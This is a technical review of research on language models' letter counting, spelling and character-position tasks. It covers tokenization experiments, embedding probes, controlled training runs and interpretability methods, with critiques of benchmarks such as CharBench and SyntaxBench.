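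| How the string was written | 10–20 letters: direct | With steps | 20–30 letters: direct | With steps | 30–40 letters: direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1% | 45.7% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 16.1% | 24.9% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 19.4% | 38.6% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 15.8% | 81.6% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

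Separating the letters improved direct answers on the shortest strings but hardly helped on the longest. Written steps also helped with short unseparated strings but made answers worse beyond 20 letters. Doing both produced the large gains. For strings of 20 to 30 letters, accuracy was 15.1% with neither change, 15.8% with fully separated letters alone, 9.1% with written steps alone and 81.6% with both.

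This accounts for much of the disagreement with Fu and colleagues. Counting many items in a single forward pass is hard even when each letter has its own token. A model can get around that limit by writing a running count, but this doesn't help if it hasn't learned how many a's are in a token like "abaa". The errors also fit this explanation, since every wrong answer on the longest plain strings was an undercount.

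Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with higher accuracy. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, putting commas between the letters raised its accuracy with written steps from 50.6% to 91.4%. Quotation marks raised it only to 87.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the longer reasoning that the extra tokens require.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) object to this kind of experiment because separators add noise, lengthen the input and make it less like the text the model learned from. These drawbacks are real, but they should mostly lower the scores on separated strings, and the scores went up. A more serious concern is that a row of quoted letters looks like a list in a computer program, and a model may have practiced counting list items. Results on a string like "abba" repeated to 40 letters are also weak evidence about a word like "parallel", whose spelling the model may have learned.

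Tests of the tokenizer should control for which letter is counted, because accuracy can vary by letter. Zhang and colleagues made strings of 80 to 100 letters, choosing each letter from z, b, r and e with equal probability. When quotation marks and commas separated the letters, GPT-4o mini counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time and e's 51.9%. Fu and colleagues had also found more errors on common letters, which they attributed to those letters repeating more often within words. That can't explain the gap here, because e was no more likely than z to appear in the strings. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the embeddings of common letters carry more unrelated information, but they didn't test this.

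### The same string in different tokens

A tester with an open model can change the split without adding separators. A tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other cuts. The word "cat" might be one token, or "c" and "at", or three single letters. The tester can bypass the tokenizer and supply any of these sequences. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses this method because the text stays identical, so any difference in the answers must come from the split.

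Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,001 counting questions, using both its usual tokens and single-character tokens. In each question, the model had to count how many times the most common letter occurred in a string of 5 to 10 characters that is normally a single token. Accuracy was 66.5% with the usual tokens and 73.5% with single characters, so the split alone removed about a fifth of the errors.

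Splitting the text into single characters also lowered the model's score on the CUTE benchmark from 68.0% to 52.7%. The model wasn't trained on ordinary text split this way, and the unfamiliar format itself lowers accuracy. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that hiding letters inside tokens does no harm, and the gain on counting may understate how much harm it does.

Zheng and colleagues also tested sums and differences of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits from the right, without commas, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. This supports Singh and Strouse's result with commas, since the gain here can't have come from extra characters.

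Most users of closed models can't supply tokens directly, but they can sometimes change how a word is split by adding or removing the space before it, as with "strawberry".

### CharBench: counting and locating

Uzan and Pinter looked for correlations in a much larger test, CharBench, without altering the strings. It contains questions about 175,000 strings from a collection of ordinary text, spread evenly over lengths of 4 to 10 characters. In two of its tasks, the model counts either the occurrences of one letter or the number of different letters in the string. In the other two, it finds the position of a letter's first or last occurrence, counting from 0.

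All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are no guide to current models:

| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first | Find last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
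| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Average | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

The familiar strawberry question, which asks for a count, was the easiest of the four. Locating a letter is harder partly because it requires more information about each token. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model needs to know only how many r's each token contains. To locate the second r, it must also know that "str" and "aw" have five letters between them and that the first r in "berry" is the third letter of that token. Counting from 1, the second r is therefore at position 5 + 3 = 8.

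The next table shows how properties of the string and its tokens correlate with a correct answer. These Pearson correlations also run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means accuracy falls as the property rises. The first number in each cell is the average over the seven models, and the second is for GPT-4o.

| Property | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first | Find last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
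| Word length | −0.21 / −0.10 | −0.38 / −0.30 | −0.19 / −0.14 | −0.19 / −0.18 |
| Correct answer | −0.31 / −0.34 | −0.23 / −0.10 | −0.31 / −0.17 | 0.07 / −0.13 |
| Correct answer ÷ word length | −0.14 / −0.24 | 0.36 / 0.46 | −0.27 / −0.13 | 0.18 / −0.07 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 / 0.01 | −0.14 / −0.11 | 0.00 / 0.06 | −0.04 / 0.02 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 / −0.08 | −0.22 / −0.18 | −0.16 / −0.16 | −0.13 / −0.19 |
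| Length of the token with the letter | – | – | −0.23 / −0.25 | −0.15 / −0.26 |

The number of tokens has almost no relation to accuracy at counting a letter. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of errors in locating a letter is the length of the token that contains it. Uzan and Pinter conclude that token properties matter little for counting, but that longer tokens make positions harder to work out. They place this conclusion between the views of researchers who blame tokenization and those who dismiss it, and they put Xu and Ma, and Fu and colleagues, in the second group.

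The contrast between counting and locating letters is less clear than it sounds. The paper measured the length of the letter's own token only for the locating tasks, so the table can't show whether it matters for counting too. The only measure of token length shared by all four tasks is characters per token, and its averages for counting a letter and for locating one are nearly equal. Across the seven models, the letter's position predicted errors in finding the first occurrence better than token length did. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correct answers.

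Some of the correlations may reflect guessing. GPT-3.5 was right about a letter's last occurrence more often when it was near the end of the string (a correlation of 0.47), and Uzan and Pinter report that models tended to give positions that were too high. Models also did better at counting the distinct letters in a string when few letters repeated. That would happen if they gave the length of the string, which is the right answer whenever every letter is different.

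Mistral 7B beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B at counting a letter, perhaps for a similar reason. Its accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose (−0.53), while Llama's hardly changed (−0.01), which suggests that Mistral tended to give low answers. Uzan and Pinter balanced the lengths of the strings, but they don't describe balancing the counts.

### SyntaxBench: does accuracy fall with more tokens?

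Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *SyntaxBench* and firmly concluded that the tokenizer was to blame. The benchmark, from October 2026, has five main tasks: giving the length of a string, saying whether it contains a letter, recognizing palindromes, finding the longest string in a list, and calculating the number of edits that separate two strings. A sixth task is to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words.

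The main tasks use both English words and random strings of lowercase letters with the same distribution of lengths. There are 200 items of each kind, or 400 for the yes-or-no tasks. Larni and colleagues tested eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on these items, with zero, one or four solved examples.

The paper's most emphasized result is about finding the length of a string, a different task from counting a particular letter. With no solved examples and thinking mode off, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for those with six or more tokens. The fall was smaller with thinking mode on. Accuracy was higher on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens.

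Larni and colleagues also compared words with random strings for each combination of model, task and prompt setting. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a clear difference in 25 of the 197 combinations, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. They attribute most of this to tokenization. English words averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings 1.9, so the model receives random strings in a form closer to separate letters.

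That explanation doesn't fit the fall from 97.7% to 46.2%. Words that fit into a single token were the easiest, but they should be among the hardest if packing letters into long tokens caused the errors. "Terminal" has eight letters in one token, and the models answered 43 of 44 questions in its group correctly. Having more tokens can't fully explain the errors either, because most of the models did better on random strings than on English words of the same length, even though the random strings take more tokens.

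Word length is a more likely cause of much of the fall. At 3.2 characters per token, a word of six tokens has about 19 letters, and a model is less likely to get its exact length right. Rarity probably contributes too, since the English words come from a dictionary list that includes "osphresiology", the study of smells. Length also confounds the comparison at equal numbers of tokens, because six tokens of a random string hold only about 11 letters.

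A fairer test would use words of exactly eight letters and similar frequency, divided into groups of one, two, three and four tokens. If accuracy still fell as the number of tokens rose, the split would be a likely cause. Until someone reports such a comparison, the drop shows only that long, rare words with many tokens are harder than short, common ones with few.

The scores for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 are another reason for caution. They are for direct answers after four solved examples, with English words first and random strings second:

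| Task | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length | 75.5% / 64.0% | 79.0% / 97.0% | 91.5% / 100.0% |
| Containing a letter | 77.5% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 98.8% | 98.5% / 99.2% |
| Palindromes | 72.0% / 94.8% | 90.5% / 96.8% | 91.2% / 95.2% |
| Longest string | 48.5% / 47.5% | 74.5% / 89.0% | 94.0% / 98.5% |
| Number of edits | 23.0% / 29.0% | 34.0% / 45.5% | 36.5% / 49.5% |
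| Text between two positions | 0.0% / – | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% |

The smallest model was better at giving the length of English words than of random strings, while the larger two were better with random strings. The three models presumably share a tokenizer, so tokenization alone can't explain the reversal. The smallest model may have learned the lengths of some words but couldn't yet add up the lengths of tokens.

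Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose by 16 points on the length of English words and by 21 on recognizing whether a word contains a letter. A larger model can evidently overcome much of the difficulty on these tasks, even though it receives the letters no more directly than a smaller one. Accuracy improved far less on calculating edits and almost not at all on finding text by position.

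### What correlations between tokens and errors can't show

Fu and colleagues, CharBench and the token counts in SyntaxBench all compare one subword-tokenized string with another. This can show whether some splits are worse than others, but not how well a model would do without subword tokens, because none of the models was trained without them.

An invented example makes the difference clear:

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
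|---|---|
| Words in one token | 60% |
| Words in two tokens | 60% |
| Words in three tokens | 60% |
| Words with every letter supplied separately | 90% |

Among the ordinary words, the correlation between the number of tokens and accuracy is exactly zero, yet hiding the letters lowers this model's accuracy by 30 points. A researcher who used only the first three rows would wrongly conclude that the tokenizer was not to blame, when it had largely caused the failure. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because word length can produce a strong correlation between the number of tokens and accuracy even if the split has no effect.

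Real models can show a large gap of this kind, as Llama 3.3 70B did when Edman and colleagues rewrote English words in Amharic characters. The tokenizer isn't responsible for the whole gap, but no correlation among ordinary words would have predicted it.

To learn what removing the tokenizer would do, researchers have to train models that differ only in their input. *TokSuite* (2025) partly does this with 14 models that share the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data but use different tokenizers. Its test covers everyday variations in text that change the token split, so it doesn't settle the question for letter counting. Wang and colleagues compared byte-level models with subword models on CUTE, which comes closer to answering it.

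Even these comparisons can't hold everything fixed. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of models whose tokenizers differ in one setting. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with longer tokens trained on more text and had more chances to learn how words are spelled. If both had trained on the same amount of text instead, the model with shorter tokens would have processed more tokens and used more computation.

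## How a model learns the spelling of its tokens

Llama 3.1 8B spelled nearly all the words in CUTE correctly, and it can only have learned their letters from its training text. That text contains several kinds of evidence about spelling, most of it indirect.

### Clues in ordinary text

Training text contains little direct evidence of how words are spelled, because readers can see the letters for themselves and writers seldom mention them. Some pages do spell words out ("t h e") or list them alphabetically. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți et al., 2025) compares spelling to the common-sense facts that people leave unsaid because everyone knows them.

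A model gets more help from the tokenizer's inconsistency. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, show how an early GPT tokenizer cuts one word and its relatives:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| dictionary, after a space | dictionary |
| dictionary, with no space | d·ictionary |
| dictionaries, after a space | diction·aries |
| dictionaries, with no space | d·iction·aries |
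| dicionary (a typo) | d·icion·ary |

All five appear in similar sentences, so a model predicts text better if it treats them as related. It could memorize each connection separately, but learning the letters of each token is a more general solution because it also covers splits that the model has never seen.

Kaushal and Mahowald counted the different ways 466 common long words were split into tokens in a sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found an average of about 213 per word. Differences in capitalization account for about six of these, and including versions with and without a space brings the number to about 18. Most of the rest come from typos and variants such as "play-station". The count exaggerates the evidence because a split that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a million times.

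Grammar also provides clues to a token's spelling. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. A model that can tell from the surrounding words that a token is an adverb can guess that it probably contains a y.

### Reading letters out of the embeddings

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) tested how much a model retains of its tokens' spelling. They built a probe that receives only a token's embedding and writes out the token's letters one at a time. They trained the probe on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary, keeping the embeddings fixed, and tested it on 1,000 others. The probe can spell a new token only if the embeddings record letters consistently across tokens.

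| Source of the embeddings | Spelled exactly | Spelled exactly, with similar tokens removed from the probe's training |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 32.9% | 16.5% |
| AraBERT-Large (Arabic) | 40.9% | 19.5% |
| Random numbers | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters because a probe that has seen "dog" can easily spell "dogs". Removing such related words halved the scores, but they stayed well above zero. Many wrong answers were partly right. The probe spelled "Reed" as "Redd" and "metals" as "metrys", though its "wive" for "find" was further off.

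A low score on this probe is weak evidence that the letters are missing. Itzhak and Levy also tried the probe on CharacterBERT, a model that computes each word's embedding from its letters. With similar words removed, the probe spelled only 12.9% of CharacterBERT's words, compared with 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base, which never receives letters.

Itzhak and Levy then trained a new RoBERTa-Large whose embeddings contained the spellings from the start. After 1,000 training steps, it was no better at predicting missing words than a model with ordinary embeddings. They suggest that a model learns as much spelling as it needs for this task without being given the spellings. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found consistent gains on standard benchmarks from building letters into the embeddings, so whether spelling helps general language modeling is still in dispute.

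Kaushal and Mahowald tested an easier task, telling whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet, using equal numbers of tokens with and without it, so guessing would score about 50. The probes did best on GPT-J, scoring 93.7 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed letters and false alarms.

That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, argue that the published averages are the scores for the letter z alone. Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown supports this. The easiest letters score above 93 and four of the vowels score between 83 and 86, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 93.7. Sato and Sasano repeated the test and corrected a second problem. Long tokens contain more letters, so a probe can do well by answering "yes" for long tokens. In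 their version, the tokens with and without the letter have the same lengths.

| Model | Kaushal and Mahowald (F1) | Sato and Sasano (accuracy) | Accuracy with lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1% | 67.1% |

The corrected scores still show that embeddings contain information about letters, and that the embeddings of GPT-J, by far the largest of the three models, contain the most. But a probe that tests whether "parallel" contains an l doesn't measure how many l's it has or where they are. The embeddings may not hold the whole spelling. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that they encode spelling incompletely beyond the first letter, and that later layers of the network supply the rest.

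Kaushal and Mahowald also used their probe to test where the spelling information comes from. The probe detected 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters. This small gap suggests that alphabetical lists are not the main source, because they should make first letters easier to detect. Grammar explained only part of the result. Probes that received a token's likely part of speech, without its embedding, averaged 52 to 61 and did best on s and y, which appear in common word endings.

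To test the effect of inconsistent splits, they trained small word-embedding models on text split in different ways. Replacing 5% of the usual splits with random ones raised the score from 63.2 to 66.0, but replacing half lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then appeared too rarely in a small training text. *StochasTok* later used random splits to train language models and also got better results on spelling.

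### Training runs that separate the clues

Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT, a small GPT-style network, several times, altering the training text or the tokenizer each time, and then probed its embeddings for letters. The full runs used about 13 billion tokens of web text. Random guessing would score 50% in every probe.

| Training text | "she dreams she is dreaming." becomes | Subword tokens | Whole words as tokens |
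|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | she dreams she is dreaming. | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| A fixed random string for each word | wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans. | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| A new random letter in every place | xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjsrumez. | 58.2% | 50.0% |

In the second row, "she" is always "wij", so the network can still learn grammar and meaning. But "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer look alike, and related words no longer share endings. With whole words as tokens, accuracy falls to chance, so everything the whole-word network had learned about letters in ordinary English depended on words with similar meanings or roles having similar spellings.

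The third row is more surprising because a network with subword tokens learned something about letters from random text, which has no spelling. The order of the tokenizer's merges explains this. If t+h is near the top of the merge list, the tokenizer will usually join a t to a following h, so a token that ends in t will seldom come before one that starts with h. All letter pairs are equally common in random text, so only the merges can make this sequence rare. A network that learns which tokens rarely follow each other has therefore learned something about the letters at their edges.

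To check this, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer whose vocabulary contained every string of one to three letters, with the merges in shuffled order. On random text, the probe's accuracy was 62.4%. It fell to 50.1% when they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removes any trace of the merges. Accuracy also depended heavily on the letter's position. In tokens that begin a word, the probe scored 90.6% for the third letter, which is next to the cut, and 49.8% for the first, which is farthest from it.

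English spelling also has regularities. "Ck" rarely begins a word, for example, and "tch" usually follows a short vowel. To measure their effect without BPE merges, Sato and Sasano cut ordinary English into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" became ent·erp·ris·e. They compared the result with BPE on tokens of up to three letters.

| Tokenizer | Tokens that begin a word | Tokens later in a word | All |
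|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three letters | 50.1% | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| BPE | 75.3% | 86.2% | 80.4% |

They attribute the 30-point difference in the first row to spelling rules, because the earlier letters in a word limit what a later token can contain. They attribute the 25-point difference in the first column to merges.

Both attributions are plausible but too simple. The first token of a word also limits what can follow it, so its embedding should reflect at least the token's last letter, and the paper doesn't explain why the score is no better than chance. The 25-point advantage may come partly from meaning rather than merges, because BPE's short tokens are frequent strings, including many complete words, while the other tokenizer takes the first three letters of any word.

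The effects of meaning and grammar were smaller. Words beginning with "sl", such as "slip" and "slide", often have related meanings, so their embeddings may be similar. To prevent this from helping the probe, Sato and Sasano ensured that the letter before the target letter was never the same in training and test words. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. Doing the same with the letter after the target gave 57.8%. They also stripped endings from the training text to remove grammatical clues. Accuracy was 58.2% without inflections such as "-s" and "-ed", and 57.3% when endings such as "-ly" and "-tion" were removed as well.

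These drops of three to four points overlap, since "-ly" is both a letter pair and a grammatical ending. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the runs without endings used whole words or BPE. If they used BPE, the right baseline is 66.7% and grammar accounts for more than the paper claims. *Beyond the Spelling Miracle* (Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) separately supports a link with meaning, since it found that models encode prefixes, suffixes and stems better than meaningless substrings.

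The training runs show that each kind of clue can teach a small network about letters, but not how much each contributes in a large model. A large model may learn far more from word lists and spelled-out words, which Sato and Sasano did not remove from their training text.

### Why the skill appears late

Cosma and colleagues studied how long learning takes when nearly all these clues are absent. They invented vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 random strings, each four, six or eight characters long, and made 16-word sentences from them. They then trained small networks on 19 tasks using these sentences, none of which involves counting. Seven of the tasks rearrange, remove or replace whole words. The other twelve involve letters, such as reversing a word, removing a letter or capitalizing every third letter.

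A network receives each intact word as one token but a misspelled word letter by letter. For instance, removing the r's from "Strawberries are red" gives "Stawbeies ae ed", which the network has to write in single letters. It can learn which letters a token contains only from many such examples.

Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or its words were longer, but these changes affected the word tasks much less. Larger networks showed the rise sooner. The table shows when learning began for four-letter words. Cosma and colleagues define the start of learning as the step at which accuracy passes 0.5%.

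| Parameters in the network | 8,192 words | 16,384 words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | Not within 750,000 steps | – |
| 45 million | 180,000 steps | 260,000 steps | 1.44 |
| 150 million | 81,000 steps | 110,000 steps | 1.36 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with percolation, a theory of how separate links join into a network. Picture every token as a dot on the left of a page and every letter as a dot on the right. Each time the model learns that a token contains a letter, it draws a line between them. Early lines form small, separate clusters. Once there are enough of them, a few more lines join most of the clusters together, and at that point, according to the theory, the model can generalize to combinations it hasn't practiced. For V tokens of K letters each, the threshold grows in proportion to

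√(V × K)

Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay learning by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, which is close to both ratios in the table. When Cosma and colleagues rescaled their training curves by this quantity, the curves for different vocabulary sizes lined up.

The fit supports the formula, but the scoring may partly explain the sudden improvement. For a sentence of 16 four-letter words, raising per-letter accuracy from 95% to 99% would raise the exact-match score from about 4% to 53%, so steady improvement can look like a jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact match changes the curves, but they cite earlier work in which softer measures turned upward at the same point.

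They also tried sentences from Wikipedia with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, which have 50,000 and 32,000 tokens. The standard network failed to learn the letters during training. These networks were small and trained only on the 19 tasks, so a real language model might still succeed. In ordinary training, a model also benefits from alternative splits, spelling patterns and grammar, which random words lack.

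The effect of vocabulary size may be hard to see among released models for the same reason. Edman and colleagues found no clear difference by vocabulary size on CUTE, but their models also differed in parameter count and training data, and either difference could hide such a delay.

### Words that a model is likely to misspell

Evidence conflicts on whether models know the spelling of frequent tokens better than that of rare ones. Itzhak and Levy's probe did better on frequent tokens, while Kaushal and Mahowald's did slightly better on infrequent ones. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) asked models to spell words directly and found opposite frequency patterns in T5-XXL and Google's PaLM models. T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, had additional training on spelling, while the PaLM models had only 20 examples in the prompt.

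| Frequency of the English words | T5-XXL | PaLM 8B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common 1% | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| 1–10% | 85% | 62% | 99% |
| 10–20% | 91% | 70% | 99% |
| 20–30% | 90% | 71% | 99% |
| Least common half | 90% | 69% | 99% |

T5 did worst on the most common words because its tokenizer keeps 87% of them whole. A model trained on spelled-out words can learn how to spell pieces that recur in other words, but this doesn't help with a word that has its own token. PaLM 8B did worst on the rarest words, presumably because it had seen the common words far more often. A model sees more evidence about a common word, but the word is also more likely to be a single token, which makes its spelling harder to learn, and either effect can be larger.

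Token length is a more reliable guide to how well a model can spell a token. In Sato and Sasano's test, accuracy fell from 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters to 62.3% for tokens of seven or more, which made up 43% of the vocabulary. After Itzhak and Levy removed similar tokens from their probe's training data, it could spell almost no tokens of six or more characters. Uzan and Pinter also found that models locate letters less accurately in longer tokens.

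All these models are old, and PaLM 540B was already almost perfect on English in 2022. A tester who uses only common words should expect a large current model to spell nearly all of them. Errors are more likely in these groups:

- Long words that fit in one token, especially when the tokenizer also keeps their plurals and capitalized forms whole. The model then seldom sees the word in pieces.
- Long tokens that are rare in the training text. "Riedenheit", a single token for GPT-4o, is a candidate. No study here tests such tokens separately, but they combine a hidden spelling with little evidence about it.
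- Names and borrowed words whose spelling doesn't follow the usual patterns. This is also an inference, from the help that regular spelling gave nanoGPT.
- Words in languages with little training text. PaLM 540B spelled only 63% of Thai words correctly. Llama 3.3's high scores in Amharic show that this doesn't hold when the tokenizer separates the characters.

Adverbs in "-ly", plurals in "-s" and random strings of consonants should be easier to spell, so a list full of them will make a model look better at spelling than it is.

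For OpenAI's models, these lines collect the tokens that consist of a space and at least eight unaccented letters:

```python
import tiktoken

enc = tiktoken.get_encoding("o200k_base")
long_tokens = [b.decode() for b in enc.token_byte_values()
               if b.startswith(b" ") and b[1:].isalpha() and len(b) >= 9]
```

The list will include words from many languages. A tester can pick thirty English words without common endings and match each with a word of the same length and similar frequency that the tokenizer splits. The tester can then ask the model to spell all sixty, placing each word mid-sentence because the space before it keeps a single-token word whole. If the model misspells mainly the single-token words, it probably hasn't learned their letters. If it spells both groups correctly but still miscounts letters, more training on spelling is unlikely to help.

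## Why a model can encode the letters and still answer wrongly

A model that counts two l's in "parallel" may have learned the wrong spelling, or it may have the right spelling in its hidden states and fail to turn it into a count. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, but they need different fixes.

| What a tester finds | Likely problem | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The model misspells the word | It lacks some of the letters | Training on spelling, or an input with separate letters |
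| It spells the word but miscounts in a direct answer | It can produce the letters but doesn't use them in a single forward pass | Having it write the letters before it answers |
| It writes the letters correctly and still miscounts | The counting itself | A written running count, or code |

The second row is the puzzling one, and researchers have looked inside models to explain it. Probes can find information in a hidden state, but they don't show whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes. Most of the evidence about letters comes from probes, and researchers disagree mainly about how much a successful probe proves.

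### Spelling one token, letter by letter

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* examines four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gives three solved examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then a string to spell, which has at least five letters and reaches the model as one token. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly. Amber, an open model with a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% correctly.

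The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters, using only the token's embedding. In every model except Amber, the first-letter probe was correct more than 80% of the time, but probe accuracy fell with each later position. The models' own spelling accuracy fell much less.

The researchers applied the same kind of probe after every layer, at the position just before the next letter, to see where in the network the later letters become available. For the third letter of "token", for example, the text so far is "token : t o" and the correct output is "k". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dropped in the middle, and then rose sharply. In Llama 3 8B, the rise came a little before the halfway point. In three of the four models, it came at the layer where attention to the original token was strongest.

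High probe scores in the last layers may reflect the letter the network is about to write, such as "k", rather than a stored spelling. The letters already written also make the next one easier to predict, since few letters are likely to follow "l i b e r".

A second experiment is more convincing because it changes the network. The researchers switched off the 100 neurons (single units inside the layers) that contributed most to a given letter position. Llama 3 8B lost little accuracy for the first or second letter, but much more for the third and later ones.

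The paper concludes that models learn to spell words out as a separate task, so a model that can spell a word may still be unable to reverse it or insert a letter. The paper tested only spelling, but its conclusion fits the large gap between spelling and insertion scores on CUTE.

### Models at chance, probes above 80%

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tests direct counting in twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model's most likely next token is taken as its answer. The base models scored close to 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing randomly among 1, 2 and 3, and most of the versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%.

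The pattern of answers suggests that the models were hardly counting. Qwen 2.5 3B and the Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers, whatever the word.

This also weakens some of the paper's other findings, such as lower accuracy on vowels and on words with more tokens. A model that always answers "1" does worse where the true count is more often 2 or 3, as it is for vowels and long words. The lower accuracy is therefore weak evidence that extra tokens make counting harder.

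The probes did much better. The researchers trained one for each letter and layer, with up to 1,000 words for each possible count, and tested it on new words. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy depended on where the probe read:

| Position of the hidden state | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual tokens of the word | Above 90% in the first layers |
| Last token of the word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Below 80% |

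The models must produce their answer at the final position. When they answered wrongly, the count was still readable at earlier layers. The paper therefore argues that the models work out the count, lose part of it on the way to the final position, and then override what remains.

### Copying a hidden state from one prompt to another

To trace the count through the network, the paper uses activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. One of its pairs of prompts is:

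- Clean prompt: "The number of a's in apple is" (correct answer 1)
- Altered prompt: "The number of a's in ada is" (correct answer 2)

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the clean prompt and save every hidden state.
2. Run the altered prompt and measure how strongly the network favors "1", the answer to the clean prompt.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the clean run, and let the later layers continue from there.
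4. Measure the preference for "1" again.

The preference is the network's raw score for "1" minus the average raw score of the two likeliest other answers. Suppose it is 2.0 for the clean prompt, −1.0 for the altered prompt and 0.5 after the replacement:

restoration = (0.5 − (−1.0)) ÷ (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 1.5 ÷ 3.0 = 0.5

The replaced state restored half of the difference between the two prompts. A value of 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it pushed the answer further from "1".

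The researchers repeated this across layers and positions, and for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. Information moved from the word and the letter toward the end of the prompt from the middle layers onward, but no head specialized in carrying it. The effects of attention were mostly below 5% and spread across many layers.

Unlike a probe, patching shows that the copied states affect the answer. But a hidden state for "apple" contains everything the model has computed about the word, not just how many a's it has. The researchers also used only pairs in which the model favored the correct answer to the clean prompt. If a model nearly always answers "1", most of those prompts will have 1 as the correct answer, so the experiment may trace the model's tendency to answer "1" rather than a count.

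### Do the last layers suppress the right answer?

The claim of suppression rests mainly on another method, the logit lens. It applies the network's final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and so gives the probabilities the network would have produced if it had stopped there. The paper took about 100 questions that each model answered wrongly and tracked this gap through the layers:

gap = probability of the answer given − probability of the correct answer

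The gap widened most in the final layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, attention in the final layer added about 9 percentage points, the step after attention added 8, and the same step one layer earlier added 4. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last step of the final layer.

That isn't enough to establish suppression. The sample contains only wrong answers, so the wrong answer must end up with more probability than the right one. In the early layers, the lens usually gives little probability to any digit, so the gap between the two answers starts near zero and must widen at some later layer. If it widens late, that may mean only that the network settles on an answer late. The gap also widens if the wrong answer gains probability while the right one's probability stays the same.

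Patching offers weaker support. One late attention head in Qwen 2.5 3B had a restoration of about −10% to −15%. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would be to switch off the suspected parts and see whether accuracy rises, and it acknowledges that its methods may not give a complete causal picture. It also claims that increasing model size doesn't help, but its evidence supports this only up to 9 billion parameters.

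### Probing a word when nobody has asked about it

*Character Information in Language Models* starts from an objection to such studies. The last letter of "cat" is t regardless of the question, so a probe at the end of a question may detect either information stored with the word or an answer the network worked out in response.

To separate the two, the researchers also probed the sentence 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' A model reads from left to right, so the only text it has processed before "cat" is 'The word "', and anything the probe finds at "cat" can't depend on a question. They compared the results at "cat" with those at the end of 'The last letter of the word "cat" is' in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

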